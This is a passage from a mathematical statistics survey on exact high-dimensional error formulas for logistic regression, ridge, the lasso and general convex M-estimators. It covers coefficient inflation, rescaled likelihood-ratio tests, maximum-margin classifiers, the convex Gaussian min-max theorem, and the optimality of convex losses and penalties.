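- b measures how strongly an observation pulls on its own fitted score, which it can move by at most b because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size.

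The true coefficients enter only through s. Sur and Candès sketch a proof based on approximate message passing and leave the details to a longer document. In *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) prove the limits with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, explained in the next section. They also prove that the equations have exactly one solution whenever γ < γ*.

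### Inflated coefficients

Sur and Candès simulated n = 4000 observations of p = 800 features, with s² = 5. For these values the equations give α = 1.499. The estimated coefficients, plotted against the true ones, scattered around a line of slope 1.5, so a typical effect looked 50% larger than it was. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75 in the paper's units, close to the 4.744 from the equations and well above the 2.66 from the classical formula.

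The inflation factor at the same s² is still 1.168 with ten observations per parameter, a common rule of thumb for a safe sample size. Averages over 68,000 simulated data sets were 1.170 at n = 2000 and 1.168 at n = 8000, so the limit is accurate at ordinary sample sizes.

Linear regression has no such bias. The logistic model has no separate parameter for noise, so the length of β also determines how predictable the labels are. Overfitting makes the training labels look more predictable than they are, so maximum likelihood gives a β̂ that is longer than β. In the extreme case of separation, the training labels look perfectly predictable and the coefficients diverge. α goes to infinity as γ approaches γ*.

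Correcting the estimates requires only s, which Sur and Candès estimate from the separability threshold. They draw smaller and smaller subsamples of the data until half of the subsamples are separable, which gives an estimate of γ*, and then read s off the threshold curve. In the example this gave α = 1.511, and dividing the coefficients by α removed nearly all of the bias. The correction is available only below the threshold, because no estimate exists above it (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023).

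### The likelihood-ratio test

To test whether a feature matters, analysts usually fit the model with and without it and compare twice the difference in log-likelihood to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Wilks' theorem justifies this when p is fixed. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, proved that in the proportional regime the chi-square variable must be multiplied by a constant greater than 1.

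The constant follows from the leave-one-feature-out step. Dropping feature j forces its coefficient from β̂ⱼ to zero. The log-likelihood is nearly quadratic over this short distance, so twice the loss in log-likelihood is about Dⱼβ̂ⱼ², where Dⱼ ≈ p/b is the same curvature as in robust regression. If the feature is irrelevant, β̂ⱼ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance e²/p. The product therefore behaves like

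(e²/b) times a chi-square variable.

In fixed-dimension theory, the variance of β̂ⱼ is one over the curvature, and the constant is 1. Both also hold for least squares at any γ below 1 when the errors are normal with known variance 1. In that case e² and b both equal γ/(1 − γ), so leakage raises the variance exactly as much as it lowers the curvature. For the logistic loss, the two effects don't cancel, and the variance is larger than one over the curvature.

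Without signal, the constant is about 1.5 at γ = 0.3. Sur and colleagues simulated this case with n = 4000 and p = 1200 and collected 480,000 p-values for features with no effect:

| Nominal level | Classical test | Bartlett correction | Rescaled test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.158% | 0.034% | 0.010% |

The Bartlett correction, a standard adjustment for small samples, is not enough here. The errors are worst at strict significance levels, which analysts use when they test thousands of features. At such levels, the classical test produces about 16 times as many false positives as it should.

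The 2017 proof assumes that all the true coefficients are zero. Logistic regression is then formally a robust regression in which every response is zero, but earlier theorems did not apply because the logistic loss is not strongly convex. Sur and colleagues overcame this by showing that β̂ stays bounded when γ < 1/2 and that the loss has enough curvature in the region where β̂ lies. Sur and Candès then extended the result to testing an irrelevant feature when other features matter. The constant is 1.166 when s² = 5 and γ = 0.1.

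### Overconfident probabilities

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability turn out positive. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) showed that logistic regression is overconfident even when the logistic model is correct.

For Gaussian features, the true score and the fitted score of a new case are jointly normal. Given a fitted score f, the true score therefore has

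mean αs²f/(α²s² + e²) and variance s²e²/(α²s² + e²).

The true probability of a positive outcome is the average of F over this distribution. In the example with n = 4000 and p = 800, the mean is 0.476f and the variance is 1.43. A predicted probability of 90% then corresponds to a true probability of about 70%, and a prediction of 99% to about 85%.

This happens because the fitted scores are too spread out and because, even after we allow for this, the true score remains uncertain. When the true score is positive on average, uncertainty about it lowers the average of F, because F flattens out at high scores. Dividing the coefficients by α corrects only part of the problem, and in the example a corrected prediction of 90% still comes true only about 78% of the time. Sur and Candès show that the corrected predictions are roughly centred on the truth for cases with a given true probability, but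 a user who sees only the prediction needs the average true probability among cases with that prediction to match it. Dividing the fitted scores by about 2.6 instead of 1.5 would make the predictions nearly calibrated.

Bai and colleagues prove that for small enough γ, the predictions are overconfident at every level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to γ. In fixed-dimension theory, the calibration error is of order 1/√n and about equally likely to have either sign. Their simulations with 100 features showed overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 0.25, and the curves matched the theory closely. They also trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR10 photographs with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident both with the real labels and with labels simulated from a fitted logistic model, so a wrong model can't be the only cause.

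Whether the fitted model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of F. Bai and colleagues prove that it is overconfident for small γ whenever F is symmetric and concave above zero. They also construct an F that is convex just above zero and makes the model underconfident, but only for predictions between about 50% and 51%.

### Adding a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty guarantees that the estimate exists. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, study the minimiser of

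(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢxᵢᵀβ) + (λ/2)‖β‖².

The third equation changes as it did for robust regression, and the first gains a term because the penalty adds λβ to the gradient. They become

E[V(prox(U; b) − U)] = λbαs and E[prox′(U; b)] = 1 − γ + λb,

while the second stays the same. Setting λ = 0 recovers the equations of Sur and Candès. In the numerical results, raising λ lowers both α and the variance, and an intermediate value gives the smallest squared error. A penalty can therefore cancel the inflation, but too large a penalty shrinks the coefficients below their true size.

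Salehi and colleagues derive six equations for other separable convex penalties, and their theorem assumes that these equations have a unique solution. With a lasso penalty, the equations also give the share of irrelevant features that the model selects and the share of relevant features that it misses. Simulations with p = 250 agreed with the predictions.

### From a vanishing penalty to the maximum margin

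On separable data, β̂ grows without limit as λ goes to zero, but its direction converges. The margin of a unit vector is its smallest signed score on the training data, and κ is the largest margin of any unit vector. The unit vector with margin κ is the maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine. Its decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point.

A short argument shows that β̂ approaches this direction. Suppose β̂ has length R and its direction has margin κ′ ≥ 0. The worst-classified observation alone contributes at least e^(−Rκ′)/(2n) to the average loss. Stretching the maximum-margin vector to the same length R incurs the same penalty and an average loss of at most e^(−Rκ). Since β̂ minimises the objective, its loss cannot be the larger of the two, which requires

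κ′ ≥ κ − log(2n)/R.

A negative κ′ would make the loss larger still. As λ goes to zero, the loss must go to zero too, so R goes to infinity and κ′ approaches κ. (In this argument λ goes to zero for a given data set, before n grows.)

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) recall in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss also converges to the maximum-margin direction when the data are separable. The maximum-margin classifier is thus the counterpart of linear regression's minimum-norm solution, which is the limit of both ridge regression and gradient descent.

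### Margin and test error

The shortfall argument for separability also gives the margin. Take a unit vector at an angle to β₀ whose cosine is c. If we choose it without looking at the data, its signed scores are distributed like cV + √(1 − c²)Z. To reach a margin of κ, the fit has to make up every shortfall below κ, and its perpendicular part can make up a mean square of γ(1 − c²). The largest attainable margin is therefore the largest κ for which some c between 0 and 1 satisfies

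E[(κ − cV − √(1 − c²)Z)₊²] ≤ γ(1 − c²).

At this κ, a single value of c satisfies the condition, and it is the cosine between the classifier and β₀. The limiting test error is

P(cV + √(1 − c²)Z < 0).

Montanari and colleagues prove both limits, and Deng and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in terms of 1/κ. Montanari and colleagues also cover correlated Gaussian features, for which the equations are more complicated. In their simulations with p = 800 and uncorrelated features, the margins and errors were almost indistinguishable from the predictions.

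When λ is very large, β̂ is close to zero, where the slope of the loss is nearly the same for all observations, so β̂ points along the average of yᵢxᵢ. The cosine of the angle between this average and β₀ tends to E[V]/√(E[V]² + γ).

The table compares the two ends of the ridge path for s² = 5, where E[V] is about 0.63 and no classifier can have an error below 21%. As λ goes to zero, the estimate becomes the maximum-likelihood estimate below the threshold and the maximum-margin classifier above it.

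| γ | Cosine with β₀ as λ → 0 | Margin κ | Test error as λ → 0 | Test error as λ → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | none | 24% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | none | 27% | 28% |
| 0.33 (threshold) | 0.66 | 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 37% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 40% | 40% |

The classification error depends only on the direction of β̂. This direction gets steadily worse as γ grows, so the error has no peak at the threshold, unlike the error of unpenalised least squares at γ = 1. The expected logistic loss on new data, however, becomes infinite at the threshold, because the coefficients diverge while the model still misclassifies some points.

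In this model, the margin and the test error rise together, whereas classical margin theory associates a large margin with a small error. With more features, any labelling is easier to separate by a wide margin, whether or not the classifier has learned anything. Montanari and colleagues note that a standard bound based on the margin never falls below 1 here, so it does not constrain the error.

The test error peaks and then falls a second time if the response depends on many features and the analyst includes only some of them, as in Hastie and colleagues' linear regression example. Deng and colleagues set the share of the signal in the omitted features to (1 + γ)^(−2). As γ grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak at the separability threshold, and falls again. In this example, the error is lowest above the threshold, where the classifier makes no training errors. In a similar model,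 Montanari and colleagues spread the signal evenly over a limited number of features. Above the threshold, the error falls until the analyst has included all of these features, then rises.

### Two Gaussian classes

The logistic model specifies the probability of each label given the features. In another common model, the two classes are equally likely and x is Gaussian given the label, with distribution N(η, I) if y = 1 and N(−η, I) if y = −1. Let s now be the length of η. If η were known, the best rule would be the sign of xᵀη, whose error is Φ(−s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

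Deng and colleagues show that the formulas for the threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimate and the maximum margin also apply when V = s + G, where G is standard normal. A classifier whose cosine with η is c has error Φ(−cs). We can also determine the best loss and the best penalty in this model.

**Without a penalty, squared loss is best.** Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, establish that squared loss is optimal in this model. For unpenalised losses, we can derive this from the three equations. Let a be the component of β̂ along η and e the length of the rest, so that U = aV + eZ is normal with mean as and variance a² + e². Write D = prox(U; b) − U for the shift that an observation causes in its own signed score. Integration by parts turns the first and third equations into

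E[D] = γa/s and Cov(D, U) = −γ(a² + e²),

and the second equation is E[D²] = γe². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of D is at least Cov(D, U)² divided by the variance of U, so

γe² − γ²a²/s² ≥ γ²(a² + e²).

Rearranging gives an upper bound on the cosine c = a/√(a² + e²):

c² ≤ (1 − γ)s²/(s² + γ).

Equality requires D to be a linear function of U, which happens only for squared loss. Least squares fitted to the ±1 labels therefore classifies better than logistic regression here, even though the labels given the features follow a logistic model (with coefficients 2η). This is possible because the features no longer follow a single Gaussian distribution, and maximum likelihood for the labels does not use the information in the features' distribution.

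The comparison covers only losses that have a minimiser. For s = 1, the logistic estimate exists only up to γ ≈ 0.27, while the least-squares estimate exists up to γ = 1. But the cosine between the least-squares estimate and η tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the estimate is useless near that limit.

**With a penalty, a very large one is best.** As before, a large λ makes β̂ point along the average of yᵢxᵢ. Each yᵢxᵢ is distributed as N(η, I), so the average equals η plus noise with squared length close to γ. The cosine is s/√(s² + γ), and the error is

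Φ(−s²/√(s² + γ)).

This improves on least squares, whose cosine has an extra factor of √(1 − γ). No method can do better without prior knowledge of the direction of η. The average of yᵢxᵢ contains all the information in the data about η, and if every direction is equally likely beforehand, the best guess for a new case is the sign of its inner product with this average. The penalised classifier therefore reaches the Bayes error, the lowest average error any procedure can achieve from the data. The argument works for any convex loss that is smooth and decreasing at zero, so the choice among such losses stops mattering once the penalty is large enough. Deng and colleagues mention a follow-up paper by Mignacco and coauthors on how regularisation changes the error curves in this model.

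For s = 1, the error with η known is 15.9%, and the other methods compare as follows:

| γ | Least squares, no penalty | Maximum margin | Very large penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20.7% | not separable | 18.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 24% |

The advantage of an extreme penalty depends on the model. It arises here because the features are uncorrelated within each class, so the averaging rule loses nothing by ignoring their sample covariance. With the logistic model and a single Gaussian cloud, the averaging rule was slightly worse than maximum likelihood at γ = 0.1 and 0.2. The rule also does not give usable probabilities, because the penalty shrinks all the scores towards zero and every predicted probability towards 50%.

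*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives exact errors for any fixed number of classes, each with its own mean and covariance. The formulas must represent the clusters separately, because replacing the mixture with one Gaussian of the same covariance can give the wrong error. The paper also reports that the theory matches learning curves for two-class problems on real data.

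## What the convex cases share

Ridge regression, robust regression and the lasso each led to a few equations in scalar unknowns. These equations are all special cases of a theorem that Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) prove for almost any convex loss and convex penalty in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*.

### One theorem for convex losses and penalties

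Take the scaling of the lasso section: independent Gaussian features with variance 1/n, and coefficients of order one whose histogram matches a random variable B. The estimator minimises

Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) + Σⱼ f(βⱼ),

where ρ is the loss and f is the penalty, including its weight λ. Write env for the Moreau envelope and Z for a standard normal variable, and average the envelopes over the noise ε and the coefficients B:

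L(e, b) = E[env_ρ(ε + eZ; b) − ρ(ε)] and F(τ, c) = E[env_f(B + τZ; c) − f(B)].

The theorem says that the excess risk converges to e², where e comes from solving

min over e, t and max over q, v of: qt/2 + L(e, t/q) − ev/2 − γeq²/(2v) + γF(eq/v, e/v).

The loss and the noise distribution enter only through L, and the penalty and the coefficients only through F. The expression is convex in (e, t) and concave in (q, v), so the problem is easy to solve numerically. The problem's value is the limit of the minimised objective per observation, relative to the objective at β₀.

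The theorem requires the slopes of the loss and the penalty to have finite mean square at ε + aZ and B + aZ, respectively, for every a, and B to have finite variance. Either the noise must also have finite variance or the loss must grow at most linearly. The minimising values of e must be bounded. Neither function has to be smooth or strongly convex, so the theorem covers the absolute and Huber losses, even with Cauchy errors. The 2013 proofs for robust regression covered neither loss.

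### Four equations

Setting the derivatives to zero turns the min-max problem into equations. Let b = t/q, c = e/v and τ = eq/v, and write u = ε + eZ for a prediction error and h = B + τZ for an effective observation of a coefficient. Then

- e² = γE[(prox_f(h; c) − B)²]
- τ² = (c/b)² E[(u − prox_ρ(u; b))²]
- b/c = γE[prox_f′(h; c)]
- b/c = 1 − E[prox_ρ′(u; b)].

Errors in the coefficients add noise of variance e² to each prediction, and the residuals add noise of variance τ² to each coefficient. The ratio b/c is the effective number of parameters per observation. It equals γ without a penalty and k/n for a lasso fit with k nonzero coefficients.

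To recover ridge regression, take ρ(r) = r²/2 and f(β) = λβ²/2. The proximal operators are u/(1 + b) and h/(1 + λc). The last equation gives c = 1 + b, and the equation for τ² becomes τ² = σ² + e². The equation for b/c in terms of the penalty then reduces to

b/(1 + b) + λb = γ,

which is the quadratic that the Marchenko–Pastur law gave, with b = γm. What remains is

e² = [γ(σ² + e²) + λ²c²s²]/(1 + λc)².

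For γ = λ = s² = σ² = 1, this gives c = 1.618 and e² = 0.618, as in the ridge table.

For robust regression without a penalty, f = 0 and prox_f(h; c) = h. Then e² = γτ² and b/c = γ, and substituting these into the two equations that involve ρ gives the robust system. For the lasso, the squared loss again gives τ² = σ² + e² and c = 1 + b. The soft threshold is aτ = λc, and 1/c = 1 − b/c = 1 − γP(|h| > aτ). These are Bayati and Montanari's two equations.

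### Gordon's comparison

The proof replaces the random matrix X with two random vectors. Let w = β − β₀, introduce the residuals r as separate variables, and enforce r = ε − Xw with a vector u of multipliers, one per observation. The estimator then solves a min-max problem in which X appears only in the product uᵀXw. The proof therefore has to deal with problems of the form

Φ = min over w, max over u of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u),

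where G has independent standard normal entries. The auxiliary problem is

φ = min over w, max over u of ‖w‖g₁ᵀu + ‖u‖g₂ᵀw + ψ(w, u),

with a Gaussian vector g₁ of length n and another, g₂, of length p.

Gordon showed in the 1980s that Φ is unlikely to be much smaller than φ. To compare the two random terms, first add z‖u‖‖w‖ to uᵀGw, where z is one more standard normal variable. The variances then match. For two pairs (w, u) and (w′, u′), the covariance in the original problem exceeds that in the auxiliary problem by

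(‖u‖‖u′‖ − uᵀu′)(‖w‖‖w′‖ − wᵀw′).

This is never negative, and it is zero when w = w′. Values at different w are thus more strongly correlated in the original problem, and the minimum of strongly correlated variables tends to be higher. Gordon's inequality makes this precise: for every number a,

P(Φ < a) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ a).

The factor 2 comes from removing z, which is negative half of the time.

Convexity gives the opposite bound. If ψ is convex in w and concave in u, and both range over compact convex sets, we can swap the minimum and the maximum in the original problem without changing Φ. Applying Gordon's inequality to −Φ, with the roles of w and u exchanged, then gives P(Φ > a) ≤ 2P(φ ≥ a). So if φ concentrates around some value, Φ concentrates around the same value. This two-sided result is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT). Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit Mihailo Stojnic with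 combining Gordon's inequality with convexity.

The theorem compares minimum values, but we want the length of the minimiser. Suppose that the auxiliary minimum is near φ₀, and that it rises by a fixed amount if we allow only vectors w whose length differs noticeably from e√n. Gordon's lower bound, which does not require convexity, shows that the original problem restricted to those vectors also has a higher minimum. The original problem's unrestricted minimum is near φ₀, so its minimiser must have length close to e√n.

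### From two vectors to four numbers

In the auxiliary problem for the estimator, let e = ‖w‖/√n and divide everything by n. The reduction then takes four steps:

1. For a given length q√n of u, the best direction is that of ε + eg₁ − r. The terms with u and r, apart from the loss, become q‖ε + eg₁ − r‖/√n.
2. This norm equals the minimum over b of bq²/2 + ‖ε + eg₁ − r‖²/(2nb). The residuals now appear in separate terms, and minimising over each rᵢ gives the Moreau envelope of ρ at εᵢ + eg₁ᵢ.
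3. A multiplier 1/(2c) fixes the length of w. Completing the square gives the Moreau envelope of f at β₀ⱼ + cqg₂ⱼ, up to the sign of g₂ⱼ, which does not matter. This is where τ = cq comes from.
4. By the law of large numbers, the averages of the envelopes converge to L and F.

One of these steps swaps the order of a minimum and a maximum in a problem that is not convex-concave. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the swap is valid in the limit.

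For least squares with loss r²/2, the auxiliary problem becomes so simple that we can solve it by hand. It asks for the e that minimises

½(√(σ² + e²) − e√γ)²,

with the bracket replaced by zero when it is negative. For γ < 1, setting the derivative to zero gives e² = σ²γ/(1 − γ). The minimum value is σ²(1 − γ)/2, which is half the training error because of the factor ½ in the loss. For γ > 1, the value is zero for every e² ≥ σ²/(γ − 1). Many vectors then fit the data exactly, and the closest of them to β₀ has excess risk σ²/(γ − 1).

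The same calculation covers some constraints on the coefficients. If β − β₀ must lie in a convex cone, the cone's statistical dimension d replaces the number of parameters p, where d is the mean squared length of the projection of a standard Gaussian vector onto the cone. The excess risk of constrained least squares is then σ²d/(n − d) in the limit. For example, suppose all coefficients must be nonnegative, and a tenth of the true ones are large and positive and the rest are zero. Each zero coefficient counts as half a parameter, so d = 0.55p. At γ = 1, where ordinary least squares has infinite error, the constrained estimator has an excess risk of about 1.2σ².

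### When the equations have one solution

The equations determine the error only if they have exactly one relevant solution. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that e is unique if the minimisers are bounded, but they do not give a general test for boundedness. Earlier results covered particular cases, such as the lasso with squared loss. For unpenalised strongly convex losses, they established uniqueness but not existence.

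Koriyama (2024), in *Existence of solutions to the nonlinear equations characterizing the precise error*, shows that when the loss and penalty have bounded slopes, there is a threshold for n/p under mild further conditions. Above the threshold, the estimator equals β₀ with probability tending to one. Below it, the four equations have exactly one solution with all unknowns positive, and the excess risk tends to a positive limit.

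Exact recovery sounds impossible with noisy data, and for a differentiable loss such as the Huber loss it is: the threshold is infinite. The absolute loss can achieve it if some observations are free of noise. Let ξ be the share of observations with noise, ν the share of nonzero coefficients, and M the function from the lasso section that determined exact recovery there. With a lasso penalty and a well-chosen λ, the condition for exact recovery works out as

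γM(ν) + M(ξ) < 1.

Large errors in a few observations and large coefficients on a few features thus enter the condition in the same way. Setting ξ = 0 gives the lasso condition γM(ν) < 1. In one of Koriyama's simulated settings, where 30% of the observations are noisy and 10% of the coefficients are nonzero, the formula requires about 0.93 observations per parameter. Without a penalty, the condition is γ < 1 − M(ξ), so least absolute deviations needs about 2.05 observations per parameter when 20% of the observations are noisy.

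The proof translates the scalar equations into a convex problem over functions. Without a penalty, the unknown is a function v(Z, ε) that describes how far the residual ends up from the noise ε. One minimises E[ρ(ε + v) − ρ(ε)] subject to

√E[v²] ≤ E[vZ]/√(1 − γ).

Koriyama shows that this problem has a solution and that any two solutions are proportional. Each solution of the scalar equations corresponds to the minimiser v = prox_ρ(ε + eZ; b) − ε, so these equations have at most one solution.

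For binary responses, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove existence and uniqueness in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*. Their theorem covers ridge-penalised losses that are convex, twice differentiable and bounded below, with a nonzero slope at zero and a finite mean when evaluated at a normal variable. The logistic loss meets these conditions, so Salehi and colleagues' uniqueness assumption is unnecessary for the ridge penalty.

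### Four methods of proof

Researchers have reached these formulas by four routes, and no route is best for every problem:

| Method | Features | Loss and penalty | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random matrices | correlated, often non-Gaussian | squared loss with ridge | explicit formulas, error bounds for finite n |
| Leave-one-out | independent entries, not necessarily Gaussian; some fixed matrices | smooth loss, no penalty or ridge | distribution of single coefficients |
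| AMP | mostly Gaussian | strong convexity, or a separate argument for each penalty | joint distribution of estimates and true values, and an algorithm |
| CGMT | Gaussian | almost any convex pair | limiting value of the objective, probability bounds for finite n |

Random-matrix theory needs an explicit formula for the estimator, which only the squared loss with a quadratic penalty provides. Leave-one-out arguments need only a formula for how a small change affects the estimator, and a smooth loss is enough to give one. They are also the most natural way to find the equations.

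AMP proofs have to handle flat directions in the objective, as for the lasso. Celentano and Montanari (2019) note in *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties* that exact results therefore tend to require strong convexity or an analysis of one particular penalty. The first version of the paper proves the formula for the squared loss with any strongly convex penalty, or with any convex penalty when n/p > 1, as long as the scalar equations have suitable limits. Its proof also gives the distribution of the debiased coefficients, which the 2016 CGMT theorem does not. Adding a tiny ridge term to the penalty can often provide strong convexity without changing the problem much.

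The CGMT needs the fewest conditions on the loss and penalty, but relies on Gaussian features. It is also hard to apply when the unknown is a matrix. A classifier for K classes fits K coefficient vectors at once, so the random term becomes Σₖ uₖᵀGwₖ. The covariance between two such terms is a sum of products of inner products, so it lacks the factorisation that Gordon's comparison relies on. There is still no general two-sided comparison theorem for this case. AMP can update several vectors together, and has been the main tool for deriving exact errors with several classes.

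### How good can a convex penalty be?

Since the equations give the error of every convex penalty, we can ask which penalty has the lowest error. Celentano and Montanari answer this question for the squared loss and Gaussian features, assuming that the analyst knows the distribution of the coefficients but not which coefficient has which value.

With squared loss, the effective noise satisfies τ² = σ² + γR(τ), where R(τ) is the mean squared error of estimating B from B + τZ with the penalty's proximal operator. A better penalty gives a smaller R, and the posterior mean E[B | B + τZ] achieves the smallest possible R. The proximal operator of a convex penalty has slope at most 1, so, as with the best loss in robust regression, a convex penalty can match the posterior mean only if the density of B + τZ is log-concave.

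Celentano and Montanari compare three errors:

- **The convex bound** uses the smallest R that any convex penalty attains. They prove that no convex penalty has a lower limiting error, provided for n/p ≤ 1 that it satisfies a weak technical condition. For n/p > 1, the bound is also tight.
- **Bayes AMP** is the algorithm of the lasso section with the posterior mean in place of soft thresholding. Its error corresponds to the largest solution of the fixed-point equation with the posterior mean's R.
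- **The Bayes risk** is the lowest average error of any procedure, however slow. It satisfies the same equation as Bayes AMP, but sometimes at a smaller solution, which the algorithm does not reach from its uninformative starting point.

Apart from exceptional values of γ and σ, these errors never increase from one item to the next. All three are equal if the distribution of B is log-concave. The first version of the paper shows that if it is not, then for every σ > 0 convex penalties have a larger error than Bayes AMP once n/p is large enough. This happens because more data lower τ, which separates the peaks in the density of B + τZ and makes the posterior mean too steep for a convex penalty to reproduce.

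We can see the size of the gap in the worked example for the lasso, with γ ≈ 1.56, σ² = 0.2 and 12.8% of the coefficients nonzero. Solving the equations gives these excess risks:

| Size of nonzero coefficients | Best ridge | Best lasso | Best convex penalty | Bayes AMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.288 | 0.004 |

Here, "the best convex penalty" means the best one that treats the coefficients separately. With coefficients of size 1, the noise blurs the distribution of B enough to make it log-concave, and a convex penalty performs as well as Bayes AMP. With coefficients of size 3, the best convex penalty is essentially a lasso that also restricts estimates to between −3 and 3. It barely improves on the ordinary lasso because its estimate must still rise gradually from 0 to 3, whereas the posterior mean jumps almost directly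 from one value to the other.

Bayes AMP can recover the true coefficients, β₀, when convex methods cannot. Celentano and Montanari simulated 800 noiseless observations of 2,000 features, with 1,500 coefficients equal to 0, 300 equal to 0.2 and 200 equal to 1 (up to a common scale). Their convex method searched the smallest convex set containing every rearrangement of the true coefficients. It never recovered β₀ in 500 data sets, and its median squared error was 14% of the squared length of β₀. Their theorem shows that this error is at least 6% for any convex penalty it covers. Bayes AMP recovered β₀ in 498 of the 500 data sets.

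In noisy simulations where 80% of the parameters were zero and the rest were split equally between +1 and −1, a carefully chosen convex penalty matched Bayes AMP at 0.45 observations per parameter, and both had errors well above the Bayes risk. At 0.5 and 0.6, all three differed. At 0.75, Bayes AMP attained the Bayes risk and the convex penalty did not.

It is unknown whether another fast algorithm can beat Bayes AMP, and Maleki and colleagues still list the question as open in 2026. Celentano and Montanari state the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can when there is noise, but their theorem confirms this only for convex penalties. Without noise, another polynomial-time method can recover coefficients that take a few discrete values.

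These results do not make Bayes AMP the better choice in practice, because its advantage depends on knowing the coefficient distribution and on the Gaussian model for the features. Celentano and Montanari warn against dismissing convex methods, which are more robust, and show that post-processing a convex estimate can nearly close the gap when n/p is large.

### How good can a convex loss be?

Taheri and colleagues fix the penalty instead and vary the loss. For ridge-penalised linear regression, their bound follows from the argument that gave the best unpenalised loss. Let Ψ(u) = u − prox_ρ(u; b) and x = λb. The equations say that E[Ψ′(u)] = γ − x and E[Ψ(u)²] = γe² − x²s²/γ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

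(γe² − x²s²/γ)·I(ε + eZ) ≥ (γ − x)²,

where I is again the Fisher information. The lower bound on the error is the smallest e for which some x between 0 and γ satisfies this inequality. Setting x = 0 recovers the bound without a penalty.

For noise with a smooth, positive density f, there is a simpler but weaker bound: no loss can achieve a lower error than the best ridge regression would have if the noise variance were 1/I(f). With Gaussian noise, 1/I(f) = σ², so squared loss is optimal. With other noise, the ratio of the best ridge regression's excess risk to the optimum is at most σ²I(f), and when γ > 1 it is also at most γ/(γ − 1). For double-exponential noise, σ²I(f) = 2, so the best ridge regression has at most twice the optimal excess risk, and the ratio tends to 1 as γ grows.

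The actual loss is usually much smaller than that. With s² = 1 and double-exponential errors of variance 2, the excess risk of tuned ridge regression is about 2% above the bound at γ = 2, 10% at γ = 0.5 and 34% at γ = 0.125. The choice of loss function matters more when γ is small, as it does without a penalty.

For binary responses, Taheri and colleagues give a lower bound on the angle between β̂ and β₀. Under the logistic model with s = 1, ridge regression on the ±1 labels is nearly optimal at every γ, with the squared tangent of the angle at most 0.3% above its lower bound. With s = 10, the squared tangent can reach 2.4 times the bound, so a better loss can help considerably when the labels are almost deterministic.

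They also construct a loss and a λ that satisfy the equations at the bound, for both linear and binary models. They do not prove that this loss is always convex or meets the theorems' conditions. In simulations with 100 parameters, gradient descent on the constructed loss came close to the bound in most settings.

### Where the cases differ

Binary models need the extra unknown α because the labels depend on xᵀβ₀. In the linear model, subtracting xᵀβ₀ from the response leaves noise that is independent of the features, so the loss depends on the error in the same way in every direction.

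| Estimator | Unknowns | When it exists | Best penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust regression, no penalty | e, b | γ < 1 | – |
| Ridge regression | e, b | always, for λ > 0 | σ²γ/s² for uncorrelated features |
| Lasso | τ, a | always, for λ > 0 | positive if there is noise |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | α, e, b | γ < γ*, which depends on s | – |
| Logistic regression with ridge | α, e, b | always, for λ > 0 | depends on the model; unbounded for two Gaussian classes |
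| General convex loss and penalty, linear model | e, τ, b, c | depends on both functions | can be zero in the limit |

For γ < 1 and squared loss, the best ridge or lasso penalty stays positive because a little shrinkage always lowers the error. Without a penalty, each estimate is distributed like h = B + τZ. Multiplying it by 1 − θ, for a small θ, lowers the expected squared error by about 2θτ², while the bias adds only a term of order θ². Soft thresholding by a small θ lowers the error by about 4θτ² times the density of h at zero. In fixed-dimension theory, by contrast, B grows like √n in this scaling, so the bias outweighs the gain at ever smaller θ, and the best penalty vanishes relative to the sample size.

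The best penalty can still reach zero at a fixed ratio, as in the earlier example of ridge regression with correlated features and γ > 1. It also reaches zero in a noiseless problem where the lasso recovers β₀ exactly, because τ is then zero in the limit and there is no noise to shrink away.

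## Features that are not Gaussian

Most of the exact error formulas so far assume Gaussian features, but real features are often counts, pixel values or yes/no answers. Universality means that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves the limiting error unchanged. When it holds, all the earlier equations still apply. Ridge regression is one example, as seen earlier, because its limit holds for any independent, identically distributed features with finite moments of order slightly above four.

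### Replacing entries one at a time

The standard proof adapts an argument that Lindeberg used for the central limit theorem. Use the scaling of the lasso section, where features have variance 1/n and coefficients are of order one. Let M be the minimum of the objective, divided by n, and regard it as a function of a single entry xᵢⱼ of the feature matrix, with all the others held fixed. A Taylor expansion around zero gives

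M(xᵢⱼ) ≈ M(0) + xᵢⱼM′(0) + xᵢⱼ²M″(0)/2 + xᵢⱼ³M‴(0)/6.

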